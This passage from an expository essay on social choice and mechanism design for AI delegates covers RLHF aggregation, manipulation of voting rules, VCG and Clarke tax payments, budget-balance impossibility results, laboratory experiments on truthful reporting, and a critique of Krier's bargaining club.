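Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the result nevertheless approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. Their proof depends on the median weight approaching the average weight, which need not happen when a minority cares much more than the rest. Suppose 700 of 1,000 labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and the other 300 give it +10. The average is +2.3, so the group would gain overall from more of the feature, but the median is −1, so the model would show less of it. Adding labelers in the same proportions would change neither the average nor the median.

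*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supports the view that intensity causes the problem. It considers the limit in which labelers always pick the output they prefer, so they can misreport which one they prefer but not how strongly. In that limit, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategy-proof rule that decides each issue separately.

### Is manipulation too hard to worry about?

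The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows only that in some situation a voter can get a result they prefer by lying. Such situations might be rare, or the lie might be hard to find. A single ballot seldom changes the result in a large electorate, but it often does in a group of three.

Some researchers have tried to deter dishonest voting by making a profitable false ballot hard to find. Shah traces this idea to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues, which looked for voting rules under which finding one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But four options have only 24 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all.

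Some rules allow an even quicker method, which Shah demonstrates on the Borda count. The voter ranks the option she wants to win first, then fills each remaining place with any option that does not stop it from winning. Chloe's false ballot in the table follows this method. She ranks "two thirds" first, then "none" and "one third", since neither stops it from winning, and "all" last.

Chloe also needs some idea of how the others will vote, though a little information may be enough. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) describes an experiment in which large enough neural networks learned to manipulate every voting rule examined, knowing only which option would win each head-to-head majority vote. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) points out that people could use a neural network to help them do this. An AI adviser could also learn from past decisions if the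 same group uses its delegate repeatedly. A later section discusses whether language models actually vote strategically.

The group could still choose a rule that is harder to manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends using such rules in AI training to replace averages that resemble the Borda count. This would reduce manipulation but protect members unevenly. If Chloe has a capable adviser and Ana and Ben do not, she may find a useful lie that they would miss, and they may never learn that she used it.

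## Charging members for the cost they impose on others

A group can take account of how much its members care, and still give each of them a reason to be honest, by charging them for whatever their reports cost everyone else. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace half a century of mechanisms back to this idea. The best known are the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, named after three economists who arrived at them separately.

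### How the payments work

The delegate asks all members what each option is worth to them in money and chooses the option with the largest reported total. It then pays each member the total value that the other members reported for the chosen option. If that total is negative, the member pays instead.

Let vᵢ(d) be the true value of option d to member i, and let wⱼ(d) be the value that member j reports for it. If the delegate chooses d, member i's payoff is

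vᵢ(d) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(d).

Member i cannot change the others' reports, so i simply wants the delegate to choose whichever option makes this sum largest. The delegate chooses the option that maximises

wᵢ(d) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(d).

If i is honest, wᵢ equals vᵢ and the two sums are the same, so the delegate picks the option that is best for i. A false report can't lead it to a better option for i. This holds whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategy-proof.

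In the woodland deal, worth +$30 to Ana, +$20 to Ben and −$40 to Chloe, the delegate accepts. Each member then receives the total value of the deal to the other two, or pays it if it is negative, so Ana pays $20, Ben pays $10 and Chloe receives $50. Each ends up $10 ahead, which is what the group gains from the deal. Nobody wants to lie because each member's payoff is the group's total. But the delegate pays out $50 and collects only $30, so it needs $20 from somewhere else.

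The delegate can reduce this cost by adding a second payment, hᵢ, that depends only on the other members' reports. Member i cannot affect hᵢ, so it does not change what i should report. Economists call every mechanism with payments of this form a Groves mechanism:

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(d) + hᵢ(the others' reports).

The proof covers one member acting alone. Members who coordinate false reports can sometimes gain. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Feri, Gantner and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the laboratory, and a later section discusses it.

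### The Clarke tax

Edward Clarke's version sets hᵢ to minus the largest total that the other members could get if the delegate ignored i. The payment to i is then the others' total with i's report minus their total without it. This is never positive, so the delegate never pays anything out. Members pay a tax only if they are pivotal, meaning that their report changes the decision, and the tax equals the amount the others lose from that change. Economists therefore also call this version the pivotal mechanism.

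| | Value of the deal | Others' total | Decision without this member | Tax | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 | −20 | Reject | 20 | +10 |
| Ben | +20 | −10 | Reject | 10 | +10 |
| Chloe | −40 | +50 | Accept | 0 | −40 |

Chloe can still block the deal by reporting a loss of more than $50. But she would then pay $50, the amount Ana and Ben lose without the deal, to avoid a loss of $40. If her true loss were $60, paying $50 to block the deal would be worthwhile for her, and blocking it would be the right decision for the group.

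Ana cannot gain by understating her value. She pays $20 whether she reports $21, $30 or $1,000. If she reports less than $20, she avoids the tax, but the group rejects a deal that would have left her $10 ahead. Tideman and Plassmann point out that the tax never exceeds the amount a member reports, so an honest member never pays more than the decision is worth to them.

Chloe ends up $40 worse off and receives none of the $30 in Clarke tax from Ana and Ben. Handing that money back to the members can give them a new reason to lie, as the next section explains.

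### Choosing an exchange rate

The same method works when the group has to choose a number. Ana prefers a rate of 2, Ben prefers 4 and Chloe prefers 9. Suppose each member's loss in dollars is half the squared distance between the group's rate and the one they prefer. The total loss is then smallest when the group's rate is the average, 5.

To find Chloe's tax, the delegate works out what rate Ana and Ben would have chosen without her. Their best rate is 3, at which each loses $0.50. At a rate of 5, Ana loses $4.50 and Ben loses $0.50. Chloe's report raises their combined loss from $1 to $5, so she pays the difference of $4. By the same calculation, Ana pays $2.25 and Ben pays $0.25. In a group of three, each member's tax is a quarter of the squared distance between their reported rate and the average. In a group of n, the fraction is 1/(2(n − 1)).

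When reports were free, Chloe's best reply to honest reports of 2 and 4 was to report 21. With the tax, it is to report 9:

| Chloe reports | Group's rate | Her loss | Her tax | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $18.00 | $0.00 | $18.00 |
| 6 | 4 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $13.50 |
| **9** | **5** | **$8.00** | **$4.00** | **$12.00** |
| 15 | 7 | $2.00 | $16.00 | $18.00 |
| 21 | 9 | $0.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |

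In this example everyone cares equally, but the delegate can also ask how much each member cares. In the earlier case, Chloe loses $10 for every unit of distance from her rate and the others lose $1, yet the median stayed at 4. Under the Clarke tax, honest members get the efficient rate of 9. Ana and Ben together lose $12 at that rate and would lose only $2 at any rate between 2 and 4, so Chloe pays the $10 difference. She still comes out ahead, because a rate of 4 would have cost her $50. If she lost only $1 per unit, claiming to lose $10 would leave her worse off, because she would pay $10 to avoid a $5 loss.

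### Where the idea came from

William Vickrey published the idea first, in a 1961 paper best known for its auction. In that auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid. This is the Clarke tax for a single item, because the winner pays what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have got it.

Tideman and Plassmann discuss another part of Vickrey's paper, about a public agency that wants to trade at the competitive price but has to learn that price from buyers and sellers, who can misreport. Vickrey proposed to pay sellers according to what their goods were worth to everyone else, and to charge buyers according to what their purchases cost everyone else. Sellers would then get more than the competitive price and buyers would pay less, so the agency would lose money. Vickrey saw no way around this and turned to auctions.

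Clarke applied the idea to public goods in 1971. Theodore Groves came to it through the study of teams. He showed in his 1970 dissertation that team members behave efficiently if each is promised the whole benefit of the team's output, and he published *Incentives in Teams* in 1973. In 1975 Groves and Loeb proposed Clarke's mechanism without knowing about his work. Researchers connected these separate lines of work that year, and in 1976 Tideman and Gordon Tullock named the Clarke tax.

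These results answered Samuelson's argument about public goods, which had convinced many economists that there was no point in looking for a solution.

### Whether other payments would work

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) showed that if members might place any values at all on the options, every strategy-proof mechanism that always makes the efficient decision is a Groves mechanism. This leaves a group little room to find an honest mechanism that collects less money or treats Chloe better.

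To see why, suppose Ana and Ben report a combined gain of 50 from the woodland deal. If Chloe's loss could be any amount, blocking the deal has to cost her exactly 50 more than letting it through. If the difference were 45, she would block the deal when her loss was 47, even though the group should accept it. If it were 55, she would let the deal through when her loss was 52, even though the group should reject it. The delegate can still choose only the term hᵢ, a fixed amount added to what she pays whether or not she blocks the deal.

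This argument depends on a wide range of possible values. If the delegate knew that Chloe's loss was either 40 or 60, any fee between the two would lead her to report it honestly. A group that knows something about its members might therefore hope that the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this hope is usually false. His theorem applies when the possible values are "smoothly connected". Roughly, this means that any member's values could change gradually into any other values the member might have, without passing through any that the delegate has ruled out. If the only possible values are 40 and 60, they fail this test because there is a gap between them. Possible values pass if every weighted average of two possible sets of values is also possible. The delegate could assume, for example, that all values are continuous,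 or that all are concave quadratic functions, and still have no alternative to Groves payments.

Holmström also gives a short derivation for values that depend on a single number, which applies to the exchange rate. Suppose Ana and Ben report 2 and 4, and Chloe's true rate is θ. If she reports honestly, the average is (θ + 6)/3. Raising her report by a tiny amount ε moves the average ε/3 closer to her rate, which saves her (2θ − 6)ε/9. Honesty can be her best choice only if her tax rises by the same amount. Adding up these increases from θ = 3, where the tax is lowest, gives a tax of (θ − 3)²/9 plus a constant. At θ = 9, the formula gives the same $4 as before.

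There are exceptions even when the values have no gaps. In Holmström's counterexample, one member's value has a kink exactly at the decision the group makes. Even a slight move away from that point lowers the member's value so sharply that the delegate can add a small bonus for higher reports without tempting anyone to lie.

Holmström called his theorem a negative result, because Groves payments need not sum to zero and narrowing the range of values usually does not fix that. But both theorems apply only to mechanisms that always make the efficient decision, so a group that accepts some inefficient decisions has other strategy-proof options, including a simple majority vote on the woodland deal.

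### When money is not worth the same to everyone

The proof that honest reporting is best adds money to the value of the decision, so it relies on quasilinear utility. If this assumption fails, the damage depends on how it fails.

Suppose first that a dollar matters ten times as much to Chloe, who is poor, as it does to Ana and Ben. As long as this ratio stays fixed, all three should still report honestly, but the dollar total no longer measures what the group cares about. Losing $40 hurts Chloe as much as losing $400 would hurt Ana or Ben, yet the group still accepts the deal because the $50 in gains exceeds her $40 loss.

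The delegate could correct for this by multiplying Chloe's reported values by ten and dividing her tax by ten. It would then reject the deal and charge her $5 rather than $50, and she would still do best by reporting honestly. But, as with the weighted median, the delegate has to set the multiplier without asking her.

A different problem arises when the value of money to a member depends on how much she has left. Suppose Chloe has only $40, and the woodland is her home. The most she could pay to keep it is $40, but she might refuse to give it up for $10,000. With quasilinear utility these two amounts would be equal. In a yes-or-no decision under the Clarke tax, her best strategy is still to report the most she would pay, since she pays a tax only if she gets the option she prefers. Reporting $40 protects her from a tax she cannot afford, but it also means that her loss counts as only $40.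 The group then accepts the deal, although Ana and Ben could not come close to compensating her.

With three or more options, a member may be unable to report honestly because no single set of numbers is right in every case. The extra amount Chloe would pay to keep all of the woodland rather than half depends on what she has already paid to keep half. That depends on the others' reports, which she does not know when she makes her own.

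Attitudes to risk can also distort what members report. Tideman and Plassmann cite work by Karni and Safra showing that Vickrey's auction may fail to reveal true values when the item is a lottery and bidders do not weigh its outcomes strictly by their probabilities. This matters for a delegate whose members are voting on a deal with uncertain results.

People in a group built on shared values may not want to pay each other in cash. The tax could instead come out of the gains from the deal, so that Ana and Ben give up some of the housing it brings. But if Chloe blocks the deal, there are no gains to take her tax from. The method also requires gains that members can hold separately. If the housing benefits the whole community, the delegate cannot take away Ana's share.

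The group could instead charge members in points that give them influence over future decisions. Everyone could start with the same number of points, which would remove the advantage of being rich. Tideman and Plassmann note that losing points matters to members only if there are other decisions to spend them on. Someone who cares about this decision and expects to care about little else would lose almost nothing by giving up points.

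Charging the tax in influence has another drawback, because one member's loss is usually another's gain. Suppose Ben reports 11 instead of 20. The group still accepts the deal and Ben's tax is still 10, but Ana's tax rises from 20 to 29. If Ana pays in cash and the money goes elsewhere, Ben has no reason to lie. If she gives up future votes instead, his own votes count for more, so he gains from the lie. Influence may still be the most acceptable currency for such a group, but a Clarke tax charged in influence does not give the same guarantee of honesty. A later section covers mechanisms designed around budgets of votes.

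### Whether people are honest in practice

Experimenters can test the Clarke tax by telling each participant how much money a project is worth to them and checking whether they report that amount. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rules to groups of five or ten people who knew only their own values. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful. The experimenters had expected more truthful bids and could not explain why there were so few.

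Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that people misreport because, although honesty is never worse than lying under the Clarke tax, some lies do just as well in any particular situation. Ana gets the same result from every report above 20, so she could exaggerate for many rounds without learning that it is a mistake. To see that honesty is best, participants have to understand how their payoffs change across many situations. Some participants in the experiment therefore got detailed payoff tables along with the rules, and the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47%. Letting participants experience a variety of values, without the tables, made their misreports smaller.

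Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out a related weakness. Many strategy-proof mechanisms, like the median, have bad equilibria. Suppose Ana and Ben both report 0 and Chloe honestly reports −40, so the group rejects the deal. To reverse the decision alone, Ana would have to pay 40 for a deal worth 30 to her, and Ben would have to pay 40 for a deal worth 20 to him. So neither has a reason to change their report, and the group keeps rejecting a worthwhile deal.

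The exchange-rate version does not have this problem. Every change in a report moves the average, so any lie leaves the member worse off, and honest reporting is the only equilibrium. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) tested whether this matters by comparing two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. Participants chose their best strategy significantly more often in the mechanism with a single equilibrium. A group may therefore get more honest reports by choosing a point on a scale than by voting on a single offer.

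Later tests of the yes-or-no version gave better results than the first ones, though under easier conditions. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put people in pairs to decide whether to fund a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one of them and 13 to the other. Each could see the other's payoffs. Participants were given payoff tables but no explanation of the rules, and they played 20 rounds with changing partners. Those with the lower value chose a best strategy 74% of the time, compared with 82% for those with the higher value.

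The experimenters compared the Clarke tax with a much simpler method, in which both people offer a contribution and get it back if the offers do not cover the cost. Pairs using the simple method funded the project 79% of the time, less often than pairs using the Clarke tax, but they ended up with more money. Under the Clarke tax, each person paid half the cost, so the one who valued the project at 9 paid 10 for it. The other also paid a tax, which went to neither of them.

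The journal version of the study, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, adds sessions in which participants read the rules instead of the tables. About as many participants settled on a best strategy without tables (27 out of 40) as with them (25 out of 40). In the new sessions, the Clarke tax no longer led to significantly better decisions than voluntary contributions, and participants again earned less under it. Since people did well without tables here, the poor results in the first experiments may be partly due to larger groups and to participants not knowing each other's values, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

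The Clarke tax may also do better when the group chooses an amount rather than voting yes or no. Homma and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by P. J. Healy, who compared five mechanisms for choosing how much of a public good to provide. Participants were in groups of five and did not know each other's preferences. The VCG mechanism was the most efficient.

An AI delegate could make the tax easier to understand by showing members what each possible report would cost them, but people may misreport for reasons other than confusion. In the sessions where participants read the rules, three of the 20 people with the lower value regularly bid too high. This cost them nothing if their partner played a best strategy, and it reduced the partner's tax. Three of the 20 people with the higher value regularly bid too low, which could stop the project and spare their partner a loss at some cost to themselves.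 People who cared about their partners might act this way, though the experiment was not designed to establish motives. Members of a close community may also misreport out of concern for each other, and the delegate would then mistake that concern for a weak or strong interest in the deal.

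## What happens to the money collected

In the woodland deal, the Clarke tax raises $30, but the group gains only $10 from the deal before the tax. If the delegate throws the tax money away, which economists call burning it, the group ends up $20 worse off than if it had refused the deal.

Returning the money in equal shares of $10 gives members a new reason to lie. If Ben reports honestly, he ends up $20 ahead, because the deal is worth $20 to him and his share offsets his $10 tax. As before, reporting 11 instead of 20 leaves his own tax unchanged but raises Ana's from $20 to $29. The delegate then has $39 to return, so Ben's share is $13 and he ends up $23 ahead. To keep members honest, a rebate must not depend on the report of the member who receives it.

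### Why the budget cannot always balance

Green and Laffont proved that if members might place any values on the options, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, always efficient and always budget-balanced at once.

Suppose the deal involves only Ana and Chloe. Ana's gain could be anything from $30 to $50, and Chloe's loss anything from $40 to $60. An honest and efficient mechanism must then use Groves payments, so each member receives the other's value for the decision plus an amount that depends only on the other's report. The two payments add up to

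W + h₁(Chloe's report) + h₂(Ana's report),

where W is the decision's total value to both members. The budget balances if this sum is zero. Here is W in four of the possible cases:

| | Chloe loses 40 | Chloe loses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gains 30** | 0 (reject) | 0 (reject) |
| **Ana gains 50** | 10 (accept) | 0 (reject) |

Each of the table's two diagonals contains every report once, so the h terms have the same total on both. If the budget balanced in all four cases, the values of W would also have the same total on both. But they add up to 10 on one diagonal and 0 on the other, so the budget fails to balance in at least one case.

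*Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2018) uses the same kind of comparison for groups of any size, and shows that the waste has no upper limit if values can be arbitrarily large. In the example, a delegate that never pays out more than it collects must burn at least $10 in total across the two cases on the other diagonal, where W is 0. If every value were 1,000 times larger, it would have to burn at least $10,000. The group would have no gains to cover this loss, because it rejects the deal in both cases.

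Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems every strategy-proof mechanism falls short of the best outcome for virtually all combinations of members' values. Yes-or-no decisions can avoid this shortfall for some combinations. If Chloe's loss were only $5, no member would be pivotal, so the Clarke tax would raise nothing.

The conflict remains under a somewhat weaker standard of honesty. In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) considered mechanisms in which honesty only has to be best on average, but for any belief the members share about how values are distributed. In groups of three or more, no such mechanism that treats members alike is both efficient and budget-balanced. The next section covers mechanisms that balance the budget by relying on one particular belief.

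### An exception for exchange rates

Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, found an exception for a group choosing an exchange rate. The group must have at least three members, each with a loss proportional to the squared distance between the chosen rate and the one they prefer. The delegate must also know in advance how much weight to give each member's loss.

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe prefer rates of 2, 4 and 9, and each loses half the squared distance in dollars. Their taxes total $6.50. The delegate can return all of it by paying each member one twelfth of the squared difference between the other two members' reports:

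| | Tax | Difference between the other two | Rebate | Net payment received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2.25 | 5 | $2.08 | −$0.17 |
| Ben | $0.25 | 7 | $4.08 | +$3.83 |
| Chloe | $4.00 | 2 | $0.33 | −$3.67 |

Apart from rounding, the rebates add up to exactly $6.50. Members cannot affect their own rebates, so honesty is still their best choice.

This works because the total tax is a sum of separate amounts for each pair of members:

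[(2 − 4)² + (2 − 9)² + (4 − 9)²] / 12 = 78/12 = 6.5.

With three members, the delegate can give each pair's amount to the third member. In a larger group, the delegate can divide it among everyone outside the pair. With only two members, nobody is left to receive it. These payments are not obviously fair, since Chloe pays Ben almost $4 mainly because his preferred rate lies between two others that are far apart.

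Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, give a general test for problems in which values and decisions change smoothly. Let W be the total value of the efficient decision, written as a function of members' private values θ₁, …, θₙ. In an equivalent form, their condition for a balanced budget is

∂ⁿW / ∂θ₁∂θ₂…∂θₙ = 0.

The condition holds if W is a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member, because the delegate can then settle each part with a member whose report does not affect it. With quadratic losses and known weights, W contains no product of more than two members' values, so the condition holds for groups of three or more but fails for groups of two. Laffont and Maskin list several other types of preferences for which it fails, including logarithmic and cubic ones, and conjecture that the quadratic case is the only non-trivial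 one for which it holds.

Quadratic losses also don't allow a balanced budget if the delegate has to ask members how much they care. Laffont and Maskin prove this for a related example, and a version of the two-member argument shows it for exchange rates. Suppose everyone knows that the members prefer rates of 2, 4 and 9, but each member's intensity could be anything from zero to the level assumed so far. The argument compares the eight cases in which each member either cares fully or not at all. A balanced budget would require the group's loss when all three care to equal the sum of its losses when only two of them care. Those losses are $1 for Ana and Ben, $12.25 for Ana and Chloe, and $6.25 for Ben and Chloe, totaling $19.50, but the loss when all three care is only $13.

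The delegate can therefore learn which rates members prefer without wasting any money, but it cannot also learn how much they care with the same guarantees.

### Giving part of the money back

When the budget cannot balance, a group can still try to recover some of the money. One option is to give it to a **residual claimant**, who receives the tax but has no say in the decision. The claimant could be an outsider, but not a charity the members support, because members might exaggerate how much they care in order to raise money for it.

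The group could also choose one member at random, make the efficient decision for the others, and pay that member any taxes the others owe. If it picks Chloe, Ana and Ben accept the deal and owe nothing, so the group gains $10 overall. If it picks Ana or Ben, Chloe outweighs the remaining supporter and blocks the deal. Her tax goes to the chosen member, so the group as a whole neither gains nor loses. On average the group gains $3.33 instead of losing $20. The budget always balances, but the group ignores one member's preferences, which matters less in a larger group.

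Rebates let every member keep a say in the decision. In 1997 the economist Martin Bailey proposed paying each member 1/n of the tax the others would owe if that member were absent. When losses are quadratic and equally weighted, this rule gives exactly the balanced rebates described above. In the woodland deal, it returns $6.67 of the $30 to Ana and $10 to Ben, so the group still ends up $3.33 worse off than if it had refused the deal.

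Bailey's rule can also pay out more than the delegate collects. If Chloe's loss were $25, the tax would raise only $5, but the rebates would cost $15. Ruggiero Cavallo suggested a safer version in 2006. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) describes its aim as returning as much money as possible without making the mechanism inefficient, dishonest or dependent on a subsidy. For each member, the delegate takes the others' reports as given and finds the lowest total tax that any report from this member could produce. It then pays the member 1/n of that amount:

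rebateᵢ = (1/n) × min over wᵢ of T(wᵢ, the others' reports),

where T is the total tax. Since the actual tax is never below any of these minimums, the rebates cannot exceed it.

This works well in auctions. Suppose ten members bid for one item and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Cavallo's rule always returns at least 80% of the payment, or (n − 2)/n in general. Guo and Conitzer later designed rebates with the best possible guarantee of this kind, which is

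1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

for a single item, or about 98% with ten bidders. Moulin independently studied the waste as a share of the value that members get from the items. As Yi and colleagues point out, such a relative limit can exist even though no fixed dollar limit does.

Yes-or-no decisions are harder, because a single report can ensure that nobody is pivotal. Ben's rebate, for example, can depend only on Ana's +30 and Chloe's −40. If Ben also reported −40, the group would reject the deal by too wide a margin for any one member to change the result. The delegate would then collect nothing, so it cannot safely promise Ben any rebate. The same argument applies to Ana and Chloe.

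Drexl and Kleiner prove a general version of this result in *Why Voting?*. No strategy-proof mechanism for a yes-or-no decision can pay rebates if it treats members alike, never runs a deficit, and leaves no member worse off than if they had abstained and let the others decide.

Some researchers have made progress by dropping the last of these conditions. They study public projects that a group should build when members' total value covers the cost. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) describes the usual measure of success as the share of the best possible total utility that members keep in the worst case. An early mechanism guaranteed about 10% in large groups. A later one guaranteed (n + 1)/(2n) in a group of n members, which is two thirds for a group of three and approaches one half as the group grows.

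*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) gives the first mechanism whose guarantee approaches 100% as the group grows, for any values between zero and a fixed maximum. The bound on the shortfall shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log log n for a group of n people. Going from a group of 100 to the world's population would only about halve the bound.

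### When a vote does better

If a group cannot recover the tax, it may do better to ignore intensity and hold a majority vote. In the woodland deal, a majority vote secures the full gain of $10.

Drexl and Kleiner compare the average gains from the two methods. In one example, two members each have a value that is equally likely to be anything from −$3 to +$3. If they could see each other's values and always decide efficiently, the pair would gain $1 on average. The Clarke tax leads to the same decisions but leaves them with $0.50 after tax. Requiring both to agree gives them $0.75, despite some bad decisions. With four members, the best voting rule yields about $1.13, and choosing a residual claimant at random yields about $1.22.

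Under the conditions that rule out rebates, Drexl and Kleiner prove that some form of majority voting is best for many common distributions of values, including the uniform and normal distributions. The number of votes needed for approval is

k = nL/(G + L), rounded up,

where G is the average gain of a supporter and L is the average loss of an opponent. If supporters gain $25 on average and opponents lose $40, a group of three should require two votes. If opponents lose $60 on average, it should require all three. The rule therefore takes account of how strongly people on each side are expected to feel, but not of how strongly any particular member feels.

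This result does not cover distributions in which a few members may care far more than the rest. For some of these, the Clarke tax is the best mechanism that meets the same conditions. The case for the tax is therefore strongest when some members might have far more at stake than others and the group does not know which ones.

### How the loss changes as groups grow

The waste becomes less serious in large groups because a single member is rarely pivotal. Suppose each member's value for a deal is equally likely to be anything from −$50 to +$50, independently of the others. A member can be pivotal only if the group's total is within $50 of zero. The total falls in that range about 14% of the time in a group of 100 and about 1.4% of the time in a group of 10,000.

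When the total does fall that close to zero, many members may be pivotal at once, and the tax can be large. But Hellwig shows that the probability of any tax and the expected tax per member both approach zero as the group grows. This is true even if some unknown event shifts everyone's values in the same direction.

Larger groups may not need the tax, however. Drexl and Kleiner point out that the best voting rule also approaches the ideal result as a group grows, provided the group knows how strongly typical supporters and opponents feel. If it does not, the Clarke tax can do better than any voting rule. For example, a large group that expects a 50–50 split but has no idea which side cares more can find out from honest reports of value, but not from counting votes.

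### When members can refuse

So far, Chloe has had to accept the group's decision. Suppose she can refuse the deal and keep what she has. She would then reject the Clarke tax, because it leaves her $40 worse off. She would accept the basic Groves payments, but they need a $20 subsidy.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even two people cannot generally avoid this problem. Suppose Ana wants to buy some woodland from Chloe, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. If either might value it more, no mechanism can simultaneously ensure that they trade exactly when Ana does, let both refuse without loss, and run without a subsidy. This holds even if honesty only has to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

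They also worked out how much of the possible gains from trade Ana and Chloe must give up. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible mechanism lets them trade only when Ana values the woodland at least $25 more than Chloe does. Ana and Chloe then get about 84% of the possible gains on average and miss the smaller ones. Kuzmics and Steg (2016) point out in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget* that the same reasoning applies to public projects, and to a landowner who wants to build on land that the neighbours would rather keep as forest.

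Wasted taxes are less of a problem in large groups, but getting everyone's consent is harder. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that, under mild conditions, if every member must agree, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile change approaches zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the change is worthwhile.

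Suppose each member of a large group is equally likely to gain $30 or lose $10 from a change. The group would gain about $10 per person, more than enough to compensate the losers. But a member who gains $30 can also claim to lose $10 and ask for compensation. In a large group, this claim has almost no effect on whether the change goes ahead, so the member risks almost nothing by making it. The delegate would have to pay everyone $10 and would have nobody to collect the money from.

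### Krier's bargaining club

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, proposes a use of AI agents that runs into this problem. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. One owner could hold up the project by demanding an absurd price. To prevent this, the owners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer.

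Krier argues that owners then do best by reporting honestly. Exaggerating may prevent the deal, and it does not increase an owner's payment because everyone receives the same price. This argument depends on how the software sets the price, which Krier does not explain.

Suppose three owners have minimums of $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. To pay everyone the same amount without anyone losing, the software must ask for at least $40,000 each. But then the owner with the highest stated minimum sets the price. If the $40,000 owner claims $50,000, everyone's payment rises to $50,000, and the developer still accepts. The $10,000 owner could do the same. The risk of losing the deal may limit how far owners exaggerate, but it doesn't make honesty their best choice.

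If the club fixes the price before anyone reports, honesty is each owner's best choice. When the offer is $40,000 each, for example, owners gain nothing by misstating whether they would accept it. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) shows that there are essentially no better alternatives among strategy-proof mechanisms that never run a deficit and leave nobody worse off than under the status quo. The paper excludes any mechanism that members could replace with another strategy-proof, deficit-free one that is never worse for anyone and sometimes better. The remaining mechanisms all fix payments in advance, make them add up to zero, and allow the change only if everyone accepts.

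A fixed price takes account of how much members care only through whether they accept it. If one owner's minimum is $41,000, an offer of $40,000 fails, even if the developer would have paid $1 million. Kuzmics and Steg reach a similar conclusion about mechanisms that maximise expected welfare while remaining honest, voluntary and balanced. A well-chosen price can still help, but whoever chooses it needs good information about the owners from another source.

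Krier expects that some owners will still name absurdly high prices, and suggests that those who do so repeatedly could lose voting weight or pay an "option fee", a recurring percentage of the price they claim. The fee discourages exaggeration, but it can also lead owners to understate their price.

Suppose an owner receives whatever price she names, and the chance that the developer agrees falls steadily from 100% at a price of $0 to zero at $100,000. Without a fee, an owner whose true minimum is $40,000 would do best to claim $70,000. If she had to pay a fee of 60% of her claimed price whether or not she sold, she would do best to claim her true minimum. But at the same rate, an owner with a minimum of $20,000 would claim $30,000, and one with a minimum of $60,000 would claim only $50,000. In this setting, the fee makes honesty the best choice only for an owner whose chance of selling at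 her true minimum equals the fee rate. An owner who sincerely does not want to sell would also have to pay the fee to keep her property.

Krier's other safeguard makes anyone who vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose out. This resembles the Clarke tax, except that the money goes to the people whose reports determine the amount. Suppose Chloe would lose $60 from the woodland deal, and she can block it by reimbursing Ana $30 and Ben $20. If Ana claims she would have gained $39, Chloe still prefers to block the deal, and Ana collects $9 more than she lost. The safeguard also takes away Chloe's right to refuse without paying.

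### What happens after a refusal

These results depend on what happens if a member refuses to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite, like Mailath and Postlewaite, assume that a refusal preserves the status quo. Grüner and Koriyama (2012), in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, assume instead that a refusal leads to a majority vote, with everyone sharing the cost equally if the project goes ahead. They show that every member may then accept an efficient mechanism.

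Suppose a project would cost each member $10 but is worth only $2 to one of them. If she could veto the project, she would not agree to pay more than $2. But if the alternative is a majority vote she expects to lose, which would leave her $8 worse off, she may prefer a mechanism that charges her $6. Similarly, Chloe might accept much less than $40 in compensation for the woodland deal if Ana and Ben could outvote her.

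Weakening members' right to refuse can therefore make agreement easier, but it takes the most protection from those who benefit least from a change. Krier argues that people's starting rights should come from existing law and democratic politics, because those rights affect who ends up richer. Starting rights can also determine whether an efficient agreement is possible.

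## Balancing the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty

No strategy-proof mechanism can always make the efficient decision and keep all the money in the group, so a group that wants both has to accept a weaker guarantee of honesty. The expected-externality mechanism makes honesty each member's best choice on average, but the delegate has to know what members believe about each other. The Groves-Ledyard mechanism works without that knowledge, but its members send numbers instead of reporting their values. These numbers produce an efficient decision once everyone has found the right number to send.

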